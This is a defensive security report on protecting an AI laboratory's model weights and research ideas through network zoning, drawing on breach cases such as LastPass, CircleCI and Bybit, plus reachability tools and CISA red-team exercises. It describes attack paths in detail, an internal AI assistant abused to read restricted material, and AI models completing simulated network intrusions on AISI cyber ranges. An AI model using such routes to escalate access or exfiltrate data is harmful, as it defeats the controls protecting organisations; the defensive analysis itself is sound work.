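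AWS doesn't apply service or resource control policies to an organization's management account, so this account should be used only to manage the organization. Google lets customers delegate control of perimeters to the administrators of a folder or project. The laboratory shouldn't delegate control of the perimeter around its checkpoints, since the person running the project could then remove it.

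Lesser roles can also be enough. Microsoft (2026) describes a group called Storm-2949, which probably took over its victims' cloud accounts by persuading staff to approve password-reset prompts. Several of these users had privileged roles in the company's Azure subscriptions. The group couldn't get into the main production application directly, probably because of network restrictions, so it turned to a key vault, which stores passwords and other secrets. Using a stolen account that was the vault's owner, the group changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets in four minutes. Microsoft believes these included a login for the application.

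Storm-2949 also added a firewall rule to let itself into a database, copied the data and then deleted the rule. It changed the settings of closed storage accounts to accept connections from its own addresses. In both cases, permission to change the settings was enough to remove a network boundary.

Narrow permissions did stop some of the group's other attempts. The group tried to add a credential to an application's identity, but the stolen account lacked the right. It also ran a script on a virtual machine to request the machine's own token and try to read the key vault with it, but the machine's identity didn't have permission to read the secrets. A laboratory reviewing its roles should look for any that allow someone to change network rules, list storage keys, approve private endpoints, edit exemption tags or create other roles. Nobody should hold these rights permanently in the checkpoint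 account.

### From a code editor to an AWS administrator

Attackers first gained access through identity problems in 83% of the cloud incidents that Google's Mandiant responders handled in the second half of 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). The report also describes an attack that went from an employee's code editor to full control of a company's AWS environment in under 72 hours.

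It began with the August 2025 compromise of the Nx project, in which attackers put malware in its software packages. At the victim company, an employee's editor ran the Nx Console extension, which triggered an update that installed the malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 was searching the company's GitHub environment, where it found a service account's credentials.

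The company had configured AWS to trust its GitHub build jobs, so they could request temporary credentials without storing a password. UNC6426 used the service account to obtain credentials for a deployment role. That role could create other roles, so the group created one with full administrator rights. The group then accessed files in storage buckets, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal code public. The company detected the activity three days after the first compromise.

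Google argues that a perimeter would have blocked the data theft and the shutdowns even with stolen credentials. Google sells such perimeters, but the argument is reasonable if the rule is organization-wide, since an administrator of one account couldn't remove it. But an administrator could start a new server inside the perimeter and work from there. The company would then depend on its limits on outgoing traffic. A deployment role that couldn't create other roles would have stopped the escalation earlier and more simply.

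Another attack in Google's report also started on a work computer. A developer copied a file to it from a personal device, and malware in the file gave the North Korean group UNC4899 access to the computer. The group probably used the developer's open sessions to enter the company's Google Cloud environment. There it found a jump server, changed the setting that governed the server's second login factor, and got in. The jump server was a sensible network boundary, but its protection depended on who could edit its settings. The group eventually stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

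### OpenAI's research environment in 2024 and since

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes its cloud zones in unusual detail. At the time, the company's research environment was built on Azure and used Kubernetes to run workloads and Entra ID to handle logins. Researchers connected through a VPN. The network blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations, and private links kept that list short.

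OpenAI used both kinds of boundary for model weights. Private links connected the weight storage to its environment to reduce exposure to the internet, and access required approval from more than one person. An internal service called AccessManager handled access requests, and grants for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. The company used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles so that people wouldn't request broad ones out of convenience, and humans could correct the suggestions.

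The post doesn't explain how OpenAI divided its subscriptions, whether the office used the same Entra tenant, or who held the top role. A company has good reasons not to publish these details, but without them outsiders can't judge which systems an attacker with an office administrator's account could have reached.

OpenAI no longer relies on Azure alone. ZenML summarizes a 2026 talk in which two OpenAI engineers described adding outside GPU providers, with Google Cloud as a primary partner. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* refers to protecting model weights "across multiple cloud environments". Each provider needs its own perimeter rules. An identity service that grants access at all of them could give an attacker a path between them, so it needs as much protection as the weights.

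After the July 2026 incident on its research network, OpenAI had to strengthen boundaries while researchers were working within them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reduced standing privileges, the permissions that people and programs hold all the time, and is investing in using its own models to test the boundaries continuously. In August, a significant number of workloads for its Astra models had still not moved to the stricter environment, and the company acknowledged great cost and delays to its research. Separating accounts should be much cheaper if a laboratory does it before its first large training run.

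### What a customer can check

In a rented cluster, the provider controls the lowest layers. AWS takes responsibility for the data centers, hardware and virtualization, and leaves customers responsible for their servers' software, storage settings and permissions. AWS doesn't mention baseboard management controllers (BMCs) in this division, but they are part of the hardware, so Amazon is responsible for out-of-band management.

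| | Owned facility | Rented cloud |
|---|---|---|
| BMCs and hardware switches | The laboratory runs and can inspect them | The provider runs them, and the customer relies on its word |
| Separation from other customers | No other customers | The provider's word, supported by auditors' reports |
| Network and permission rules | Spread over many devices and directories | The customer can read and test them through one interface |
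| Record of changes | Whatever the laboratory logs | Detailed for the customer's own changes, limited for the provider's staff |

This arrangement helps defend against an attacker in the office. The laboratory has no management network for them to reach, and no neglected BMCs of the kind that Moore found inside many companies. The provider can also log each policy change, so a new firewall rule like Storm-2949's leaves a record even after the attacker deletes the rule.

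The laboratory can't check whether one of the provider's administrators has tampered with a server's firmware. Auditors' reports help, but they cover general procedures over a past period, not recent changes to a particular machine. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the provider's identity system can also bypass the customer's permissions, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft with forged tokens.

Encryption could reduce this dependence. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed GPUs that prove their identity cryptographically, and weights that stay encrypted until they reach such a GPU. The provider's staff could then maintain a server without being able to read the model. The laboratory would still have to trust the chip's maker. Thiergart and colleagues also found that current hardware doesn't fully provide this protection.

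An ordinary commercial cloud also can't be an enclave in the strict sense. Customers administer it through an internet service, and although the laboratory can restrict who uses that service and from where, it can't disconnect the service from the internet. A laboratory that expects a state to target its main model therefore has a strong reason to train that model in a facility it owns and rent servers for smaller experiments.

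## What an attacker gains from a compromised laptop

A laboratory's network zones should limit what an attacker gains from an employee's laptop, whether the laboratory owns or rents its cluster. The argument that they will has four premises.

1. Intrusions often begin on staff devices.
2. A compromised device gives an attacker only what its user can reach.
3. Crossing into production takes something the device doesn't have, such as a key stored elsewhere or a second person's approval.
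4. Defenders can see an attempt to cross in time to stop it.

Production here means the systems that hold what the organization most needs to protect, which for the laboratory are the cluster and its checkpoints. If the assumptions hold, a compromised laptop exposes one employee's files and leaves the laboratory with some cleaning up. Defenders need to be able to see an attacker's attempts, because an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed will probably get through eventually.

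### How intrusions begin

Two annual reports contain the most detailed figures on how attackers get in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers the cases that Google's incident responders investigated in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines data on more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers. Their categories don't match exactly, and a dash means that Verizon's summary gives no figure for that category.

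| How the intrusion began | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 32% | 31% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: by email only) | 6% | 16% |
| Phone calls (Mandiant) or invented scenarios (Verizon) | 11% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 13% |
| Access that another attacker already had | 10% | – |
| Malicious or compromised websites and advertisements | 8% | – |

Both reports rank software flaws first, and the three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often were in internet-facing business servers. An attacker who starts on such a server doesn't need to compromise a laptop.

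Neither report counts compromised laptops. In Mandiant's figures, email phishing and malicious websites make up 14% of cases, and adding phone calls and stolen credentials brings the total to 34%. These categories describe the attack method but don't identify which machine was compromised. A caller may persuade a help desk to reset a password without touching any employee's device, while an exploited flaw may be on an employee's own computer.

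The phishing email that began the attack on the invented laboratory is also becoming less typical. Email phishing accounted for 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 and only 6% in 2025. The share starting with stolen credentials fell from 16% to 9% in a year. Verizon's figure for stolen credentials fell too, though Security Point Break (2026) attributes part of the drop to a change in how Verizon classifies cases. Credentials are still important after the first step, and according to Passwork, a password manager company, Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches.

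Intrusions therefore often begin with staff and their devices, but the figures don't establish that they usually do. They begin there often enough to justify a boundary around the office. The figures also show that the laboratory can't plan only for attacks from the office, since an attacker who exploits a flaw in an exposed login server starts inside the access zone. Both reports cover many industries, and AI laboratories may face a different mix of intrusions.

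### LastPass and the reunited keys

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. *Penalty Notice* (2025), issued by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, fines LastPass £1,228,283 and describes the company's 2022 breach step by step.

In August 2022, an attacker took over a software developer's work laptop. The developer had already logged in with a second factor, and the attacker used that login to enter the development environment and copy 14 of about 200 code repositories. The environment held no customer data, so the attacker had not yet reached any.

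The customer data was also backed up in Amazon's cloud. Reading the backups required an access key for the storage, an encryption key, and a third key to unlock the encryption key. The stolen code included the locked encryption key. LastPass kept the key that unlocked it in the work vaults of four senior employees.

On August 12, an attacker used a known flaw in Plex, a media streaming program, to break into the home computer that one of those four LastPass engineers used to open their work vault. The attacker recorded the engineer's master password as they typed it and got past the second login factor with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted. The vault held both the access key and the key that unlocked the encryption key. LastPass replaced its access keys between August 16 and 18, but the attacker exported the vault's contents on August 20.

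Storing the keys separately was a sensible precaution, but it stopped working once one engineer's vault contained two of the three. The engineer had also linked their personal and work vaults, a common practice at LastPass, so one master password opened both.

The attacker copied the backups between August 19 and September 22, taking data about 1.6 million customers in the UK alone. Most of the data in customers' vaults remained encrypted. Amazon's monitoring raised an alert on October 15, but it went to a mailing list where all but one address belonged to a sister company. LastPass's security team didn't hear about it for 18 days. A faster response to the alert wouldn't have prevented this theft, because the copying had ended three weeks earlier.

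The chief executive's message to customers, *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023), says that neither incident involved unauthorized access to production systems. This gave customers little reassurance, because the backups contained copies of the production data. An attacker could similarly steal old checkpoints from the laboratory's archive without entering the cluster, if the archive's keys were less well protected than the cluster.

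### CircleCI and a stolen session

CircleCI runs build pipelines for other companies, so it stores many of the keys and passwords their software uses. According to its January 2023 incident report, malware infected an engineer's laptop on December 16, 2022, and CircleCI's antivirus software missed it. The malware stole a session cookie from a login that the engineer had completed with a second factor, which let the attacker pose as the engineer from another computer.

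The CircleCI engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the attacker could reach those systems with the engineer's session. On December 22, the attacker copied customers' keys and tokens. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the attacker took the encryption keys from a running program. A training job that uses an encrypted checkpoint would likewise hold its key in memory.

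CircleCI first learned of the problem from a customer on December 29. It shut off the engineer's access on January 4, nearly two weeks after the theft. By the time it published its report, fewer than five customers had reported intrusions into their other systems, but CircleCI could not check for such intrusions itself.

The company then cut the number of employees with production access and added another login check for those who kept it. A stolen session cookie would no longer be enough to get in, but malware that stayed on the laptop could wait for the engineer to pass the check and then use the connection.

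### Safe, Bybit and a screen that lied

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used software from another company, Safe, to require several employees to approve each large transfer. In February 2025, attackers got around this requirement without taking over any of the approvers' computers.

The attackers began with the laptop of a developer at Safe. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that the developer fell for a social engineering attack. Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, a technical reconstruction, explains that the attackers used an apparently harmless application to exploit a flaw in a programming library and gain control of the machine. The laptop held temporary tokens for Safe's Amazon cloud account. The developer had already passed the second login factor to get them, so the attackers could use them without it. Elastic's timeline of the cloud intrusion runs from February 5 to 19, during which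 the attackers tried and failed to register their own second factor.

The attackers used the cloud account to alter the web page on which Bybit's employees approved transfers. The employees approved what looked like a routine transfer, and Bybit lost about $1.5 billion. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that an interim investigation for Bybit traced the attack to Safe's cloud systems and did not directly implicate Bybit's own devices.

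Safe attributed the attack to a North Korean group. *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025) lists UNC4899 as one of the group's names. UNC4899 also entered another company's Google Cloud environment through a developer's work computer.

Requiring several approvals did little to protect Bybit because all the approvers relied on the same web page. The laboratory could have the same problem when two people must approve copying the weights out of the storage zone. If both read the request on a page that a developer's account can change, an attacker with that account can make a harmful request look harmless. At least one approver should check the file's name, size and destination on a separate system.

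### Intrusions that mostly stopped

In November 2023, attackers broke into Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, using stolen credentials rather than a staff laptop. According to the company's February 2024 account, a token and three service account credentials had been stolen in an earlier breach of Okta, its login supplier, and Cloudflare had failed to replace them. The attackers read internal documents and bug reports and viewed source code, and Cloudflare treated 76 repositories as stolen.

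Checking a network boundary after an attack can be expensive even if the boundary held. Attackers who had breached Cloudflare tried and failed to reach a console server for a data center in São Paulo that was not yet in use. Cloudflare detected them nine days after their first access. It then replaced more than 5,000 production credentials and sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers for inspection. The manufacturers found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway.

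The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the design of its technology. The intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not announce the theft publicly. The newspaper's account doesn't establish that the intrusion began on a laptop.

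OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (May 2026) that malware in a common open-source library infected two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI found no misuse of the credentials and no sign that the attackers had compromised user data, production systems or its intellectual property.

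The affected repositories also contained signing certificates, which computers use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. An attacker with such a certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to replace its certificates and ask every macOS user to update. OpenAI was already introducing a setting that makes a device refuse very new packages. This setting would have blocked the malware, but the two infected devices didn't have it yet.

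OpenAI's account doesn't describe any attempt to enter production, so it is weak evidence that the boundary would have stopped one. This malware mainly collected credentials. A person who spent a month searching the same repositories by hand might have found a way into production. Cloudflare's case is better evidence because the attackers tried and failed to reach a data center.

GitHub's loss of internal code in 2026, perhaps 3,800 repositories, shows how much an attacker can take through a single employee's device.

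### The cases compared

| Case | Entry point | Boundary met | What carried the attacker over or stopped them | Loss | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass, 2022 | Work laptop, then an engineer's home computer | Separately stored keys for the backups | The engineer's vault held the missing keys | Customer data and encrypted vaults | The two computers supplied everything needed to cross, and the alert came after the theft |
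| CircleCI, 2022 | Engineer's laptop | Production login | The engineer's session could create production tokens | Customers' keys and tokens | The laptop supplied everything needed to cross, and a customer noticed first |
| Safe and Bybit, 2025 | Developer's laptop at Safe | Safe's cloud login, then Bybit's approvers | Live cloud tokens, then an altered approval page | About $1.5 billion | The laptop supplied the cloud access, and nobody stopped the attack in time |
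| Cloudflare, 2023 | Credentials stolen from a supplier | Console server for a new data center | Attempts to log in failed | Internal documents and source code | The intrusion didn't begin on a staff device |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Not published | Systems that build and store models | No attempt to cross reported | Details of AI designs | None clearly, but the stolen ideas were outside the boundary |
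| OpenAI's devices, 2026 | Malicious package on two devices | Production systems | No attempt to cross reported | Some credentials, with signing certificates exposed | None clearly, but the employees could reach signing certificates |

In each of the three breaches that crossed between network zones, the attacker used an employee's real credentials or session. None of the reports describes anyone breaking through a firewall. A stricter firewall rule would have helped only if it also blocked the employee's own connection, for example by accepting connections from dedicated workstations but not from laptops.

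The laboratory can check each of its laptops for the same weakness by working out what an attacker would still need to reach production after copying every file and waiting for the user to log in. If the attacker would need nothing more, the laptop is effectively part of production and needs the same protection. The check should include home computers on which staff open work accounts. LastPass took until the end of 2024 to finish giving all its employees company-owned mobile devices under a policy that generally bans personal devices for work.

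### Seeing the attempt in time

Victims were the first to detect 52% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43% the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its own report). But the median intruder had been inside for 14 days when detected, or 122 days in espionage cases.

A thief needs less time than that. The 71-gigabyte copy of the laboratory's model would take 16 hours to send over a link capped at 10 Mbit/s. In 122 days, the same link could carry about 13 terabytes, enough for six full checkpoints.

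Minor alerts also need a quicker response than they used to. Criminals who specialize in getting into networks often pass their access to other groups. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An ordinary malware warning on a researcher's laptop may therefore be the only notice the laboratory gets. It would be reasonable to end that researcher's cluster sessions automatically and investigate afterwards, even though false alarms will sometimes interrupt work.

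### What victims leave out

Most of these accounts come from the breached companies, which have customers to reassure and may face lawsuits. The regulator's notice on LastPass is more useful, partly because the company had to answer the regulator's questions. Toubba's message doesn't mention the linked vaults or the 18 days lost on the mailing list.

A company may also be unable to find out what happened. LastPass never learned how the attacker got into the developer's laptop, because the attacker had hidden their activity and a scheduled system upgrade happened at the same time. At Safe, according to heise's *Billion-dollar coup*, the attacker deleted the malware and the laptop's command history. A lack of evidence of access is much less reassuring when the intruder could have erased that evidence. The laboratory should send its laptops' logs to a system that the laptops can't alter, and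 keep them for longer than the longest intrusion it expects. Kutscher warns that the common 90-day limit is too short for espionage.

The selection of cases is also biased, because a company often has to tell its customers when it loses their data but can usually keep quiet about an infected laptop if the attacker got no further. The theft from OpenAI's forum did not become public for more than a year. We therefore can't estimate how often zoning works from three attacks that crossed a boundary and three that were contained. The cases are better evidence of how boundaries fail, because LastPass and CircleCI had little reason to invent embarrassing details. None of the six cases involved stolen model weights.

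### A researcher's own access

Zoning can't block the connections a researcher uses every day, so an attacker who compromises the researcher's laptop gets the same access, which may include the main model's weights.

Live sessions make a compromised laptop more dangerous because the researcher has already passed the login checks. At LastPass, CircleCI and Safe, attackers exploited logins that employees had completed with a second factor.

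The laboratory can reduce what an attacker gains from each session. It could give a researcher access to the weights only for an approved job and revoke that access when the job ends. An attacker would then have to control the laptop while the researcher has access, or request access and persuade a second person to approve it. This works less well for the few people who need the weights every day.

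### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

The theft from OpenAI's forum involved research ideas, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. Its July 2026 report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al.), defines these as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A better way to select training data or a change to a model's structure would count.

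Weights are files, so the laboratory can keep them on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops. RAND already asks for this at SL2. But ideas exist in code, chat messages, documents, slides and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be infeasible to isolate them completely, because people have to discuss them to do their work.

Ideas also take up very little data. An egress cap of 18 kilobits per second would be strict enough to delay the theft of the model for a year, but a 2,000-character description of a training method would pass through it in less than a second. Valuable ideas are not always complicated, either. Experts at RAND's workshop said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

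A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model and will become outdated. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if they have the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The potential gain is large, since research on language models from 2012 to 2023, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months.

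Some ideas aren't worth much protection, because secrecy slows a laboratory's own researchers and another laboratory may discover the same ideas within weeks. RAND leaves each organization to decide which ideas to protect.

For ideas that do need protecting, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization, dividing information so that each person sees only what they need. At their second security level for ideas, staff share information informally within relevant teams. The third adds formal compartments, enforced by access controls, along with network segmentation and a ban on personal devices for AI research. The fourth separates compartments cryptographically. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and all work on protected ideas takes place at approved sites.

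Suppose the laboratory has 400 staff and 20 valuable techniques. If everyone can read about all of them, an attacker who compromises any laptop can take all 20. If only 40 people can read about each one, the average laptop exposes two. Some laptops would expose far more, because the researchers who combine the techniques for the main training run need to know most of them. Those laptops would need the strictest protection.

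The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed on the basic measures and the need for compartments, but disagreed about whether the stricter levels were worth the damage to productivity and collaboration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict to be greater for ideas than for weights, because protecting ideas restricts everyday conversation and writing. A researcher who can't see another team's results may repeat a failed experiment or miss a useful combination.

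Technical controls also leave much of the problem unaddressed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing ideas. The six they added to RAND's earlier work on model weights include coaxing details out of employees, reading over someone's shoulder and learning from former staff. The workshop's participants considered such methods that exploit people the highest priority.

Employees can expose ideas without any attacker. Verizon found that source code was the type of data staff most often sent to outside AI services against company rules, and that 3.2% of violations involved research or technical documents. Blocking those services on office laptops would help, especially if the laboratory offered its own assistant.

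If an internal AI assistant can search every team's code and documents, it can let users get around the limits on what each researcher can read. An attacker on one researcher's laptop could ask it to summarize the laboratory's best unpublished methods. The assistant should retrieve only material that the person asking is allowed to read. The laboratory also shouldn't train a shared assistant on restricted documents, because it might repeat them to anyone who uses it.

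## Testing whether the boundaries hold

LastPass and CircleCI learned how much an attacker could reach from an employee's laptop only after an attack. The laboratory can find out sooner by testing its own boundaries. Analyzing the configuration finds firewall rules that permit more than anyone intended, and scans find devices that fail to enforce correct rules. An attacker with a stolen login may still get through using only connections that the rules permit on purpose, and finding out what that login opens usually takes someone who tries to use it.

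### Checking the rules without sending a packet

Reachability analysis uses router and firewall settings to work out whether any packet could get from one machine to another. Trying every packet is impossible because the addresses, ports and protocol number in an ordinary packet take up 104 bits, which allows about 20 million trillion trillion combinations.

In *Header Space Analysis*, Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown check packets in groups rather than one at a time. They write a packet's header as a string of bits, with an x for any bit that could be 0 or 1, so one string can represent billions of packets. They treat each router or firewall as a function that takes a set of headers and returns the ones it lets through, with any changes it makes to them. To check whether A can reach B, the software starts with every header A could send and applies the function of each device along each path.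 If no headers are left at B, A can't send B a packet. Otherwise, the software works backward to find which packets from A would get through.

Suppose headers had only four bits, two for the sender's zone and two for the service. Office laptops have the zone code 01, so they can send 01xx, where each x can be 0 or 1. The first firewall passes only SSH (xx10), which leaves 0110. The second passes only traffic from the administration zone (11xx), so it blocks 0110 and nothing gets through. But if a laptop can forge its zone code, the calculation has to start from xxxx, and 1110 gets through both firewalls.

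Kazemian and colleagues tested their software on Stanford University's backbone, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. Building the model took 151 seconds, and checking the restrictions between two parts of the network took 13 seconds on a laptop. Network managers told them that old rules often survive because nobody dares to delete them. The software can calculate what deleting a rule would change, so the laboratory could use it to clear out old exceptions.

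The analysis is correct only for the moment when someone copied the settings. *Real Time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues) addresses this for networks with a central controller by using software to check each proposed change before it takes effect. The analysis also doesn't show whether a permitted path should exist, so the laboratory has to compare the results with its table of conduits.

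Batfish, an open-source tool, can check a configuration before engineers install it. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, which introduced the tool, reports many violations of expected behavior in two large campus networks. The operators confirmed that most were errors and fixed several within a day. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish has since become about a thousand times faster and can analyze networks with thousands of devices in minutes. Batfish's *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* shows how to combine AWS settings with those of a company's own routers, which would suit a laboratory that owns one cluster and rents another.

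Amazon's Tiros translates a customer's cloud network into logical statements and uses a solver to look for a path. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* reports that Tiros scales to hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, routers and firewall rules. AWS also offers VPC Reachability Analyzer, which checks one source and one destination. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* explains that when no path exists, the analyzer identifies settings that would open one if changed. AWS designed this to help engineers fix broken connections, but the laboratory could use it to find weak boundaries. If changing one setting would connect the office to the checkpoint account, the laboratory should add a second barrier.

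### A route made of permitted steps

An attacker can also reach the checkpoint store by taking over or influencing one system after another. Suppose the laboratory lets its build runner install software directly on the cluster, which its safer design forbids. Leaving out the researcher's SSH login to keep the example small, the systems form this graph:

laptop → code repository → build runner → cluster → checkpoint store

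An arrow means that someone who controls the system on its left can influence the one on its right. A path of four arrows leads from the laptop to the checkpoint store, although no single arrow joins them. In total, the graph's four arrows connect ten pairs of systems, directly or indirectly.

Removing the arrow from the build runner to the cluster leaves four connected pairs and cuts the laptop off from the checkpoints. Removing any other arrow would also break the path, but researchers have to write code, the runner has to fetch it, and training jobs have to save checkpoints. The runner's access is the easiest to give up, because the cluster can pull signed releases instead.

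An analysis of network connections would have missed this path even before the laboratory removed the arrow. The table shows why.

| Step | Who opens the connection | What lets the attacker continue |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop to code repository | Laptop | The researcher's account can change code |
| Code repository to build runner | Build runner | The runner runs the code it fetches |
| Build runner to cluster | Build runner | The runner's credential can install software |
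| Cluster to checkpoint store | Cluster | The job's account can read checkpoints |

An analysis that follows connections from the laptop stops at the repository, because the repository doesn't open connections to anything else. An attacker can get further, because the runner connects to the repository and runs the code the attacker put there.

If the analysis treated every connection as two-way, it would find this path but also many false ones, because almost every machine fetches something from a shared server. To separate real paths from false ones, the analysis has to include what each account is allowed to do. If the runner's credential could only upload test results, the path would end at the runner, even with the same firewall rules.

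All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) describes a separate Amazon tool, Zelkova, that checks permission policies. Tiros and Zelkova could each give correct answers and still miss a path that depends on both a network connection and a permission. Attackers and defenders use BloodHound on office directories to map which accounts and groups can control each computer. CISA (2023) used it in a test attack and recommends that defenders use similar tools to find accounts with too many rights. Such a map is incomplete because the directory doesn't record, for example, that someone saved an administrator's password in a script.

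### Scanning from inside each zone

The network may not match its documentation. After CISA tested a US federal agency in 2023, the agency's staff found that several firewalls were misconfigured or switched off by mistake.

Staff can test the network itself with a scan, in which a machine connected to one zone tries to open connections to machines in the others. The laboratory's table of conduits permits connections between ten of the 72 pairs of zones, so scans should find only the approved services between those ten and nothing between the other 62. Trying all 65,535 TCP ports on 1,024 GPU servers would take about 67 million attempts, or just under two hours at 10,000 per second. The laboratory should scan from several machines in each zone, because rules may differ between machines.

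A connection can fail because a firewall blocked it, or because the target is switched off or has no program listening on that port. To distinguish these cases, the laboratory can put a test machine that answers on every port in each destination zone. If a scan gets no answer from a working test machine, something along the path is blocking the traffic.

PCI DSS, the security standard for payment-card data, requires penetration tests of segmentation if a company relies on it to keep other systems outside the standard's scope. The company must run these tests at least every 12 months, or every six months if it is a service provider, and after any change to the segmentation. The tests must cover every segmentation method in use. The testers can work for the same company but must be independent of the staff who run the systems.

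That is a sensible minimum for a manual test, but the laboratory could run automated scans every night. The standard's test is also too narrow for the laboratory, because it checks whether card systems are isolated from systems that should have no access to them. The researcher's laptop is supposed to have access to the login server, and an isolation test doesn't measure what an attacker could do from there.

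Ordinary scans can also miss errors that let forged addresses through. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network to test AI models' hacking skills, and NCSC helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a router error let a model forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. A scan from the machine's real address would probably not have found the error.

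### CISA's test attacks

In an assumed-breach exercise, the organization gives testers a foothold, such as a researcher's laptop with the usual software and a live session, and measures how far they get. This skips weeks of phishing and directly tests how well zoning limits an intruder's movement.

CISA's red teams, which simulate attackers, usually have to break into the target network themselves. The table compares three of their published assessments, the last of which is from CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*.

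| | Infrastructure organization, 2022 | Federal agency, 2023 | Another infrastructure organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Two phished workstations | Unpatched web server, then a phished workstation | Web shell left over from an earlier security test |
| Boundaries crossed | Between sites and subnets | Within the Unix and Windows networks, then into partner organizations | From the internet-facing zone to the internal network, then to sensitive systems |
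| What stopped the team | A second login factor at one sensitive system, lack of time at another | Lack of Windows credentials, until it phished a user | No path found to the industrial equipment's subnet |
| Detection | None during the intrusion | None for five months | Partial, after CISA reported the flaw |

In the 2022 assessment, the organization had divided its network by site and by subnet, but the assessment team crossed both kinds of boundary using connections that the firewall rules allowed. The firewalls let the central software management server connect to similar servers at every other site, so the team used it to move between sites. One site also had a private subnet that only domain controllers, the servers that run the office directory, could reach from outside. The team already controlled the directory, so it entered the subnet through the domain controllers.

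The federal agency's case is better evidence for separate credentials than for firewalls. CISA's team took over the agency's whole Solaris (Unix) network but couldn't enter the Windows network because it had no working Windows account. CISA rated the segmentation between the two networks as insufficient, and once the team obtained Windows credentials by other means, it showed that it could cross between them. CISA thought a real attacker might have got into the Windows network by patiently guessing weak passwords.

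In the same assessment, the team confirmed two weaknesses that matter to an AI laboratory. It gained full control of the Solaris network by capturing the password a vulnerability scanner used to log in to each machine. It also mounted the network's file shares and forged numeric user IDs to read every file. An attacker could do the same to a checkpoint store that accepts user IDs from its clients without verifying them.

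In the third assessment, the team sent phishing emails to 13 people. One ran the malicious files, but a security product blocked them. An assumed-breach exercise would have skipped this step, because the product might not stop the next attempt. The team got in through the leftover web shell, a program that runs commands sent to a web server, and found a file share with hundreds of users' home directories. The share accepted root access from other machines, and the team took 61 private SSH keys from it. Two of the accounts had root access to hundreds of servers. The team also took over a deployment server, whose key opened six sensitive systems.

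The team never found a path to the isolated subnet with the industrial equipment. However, it did open a monitoring interface for that equipment by going through a staff member's computer and using credentials saved in the person's home directory.

Most of the defenders noticed very little. In 2022, after breaking in, the team took 13 actions meant to provoke a response, and the defenders did not respond to ten of them. The ten included a port scan from inside the network and the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside system. At the federal agency, a bug in the team's software sent 8 gigabytes over the network in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it.

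The defenders in the third assessment did much better, at least on their Linux systems. They reduced the team's access to four machines before the organization asked them to stand down so that the test could continue. They found the compromised deployment server because someone was using its root key at unusual times. A proxy probably blocked the team's first attempt to send out a gigabyte, but the team successfully sent it in 100-megabyte pieces. The 71-gigabyte copy of the laboratory's model would need only 710 pieces of that size, so alarms should count total traffic as well as the size of each transfer.

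None of these three organizations is described as an AI laboratory, but in each one the team crossed boundaries with real credentials and ordinary management tools, as the attackers did at LastPass, CircleCI and Safe.

### AI models on simulated networks

A red team takes months, but AI models can now do some of the same work in hours. AISI measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. In one 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI limited each model to 10 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. On average, GPT-4o (released in 2024) completed 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the user. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack.

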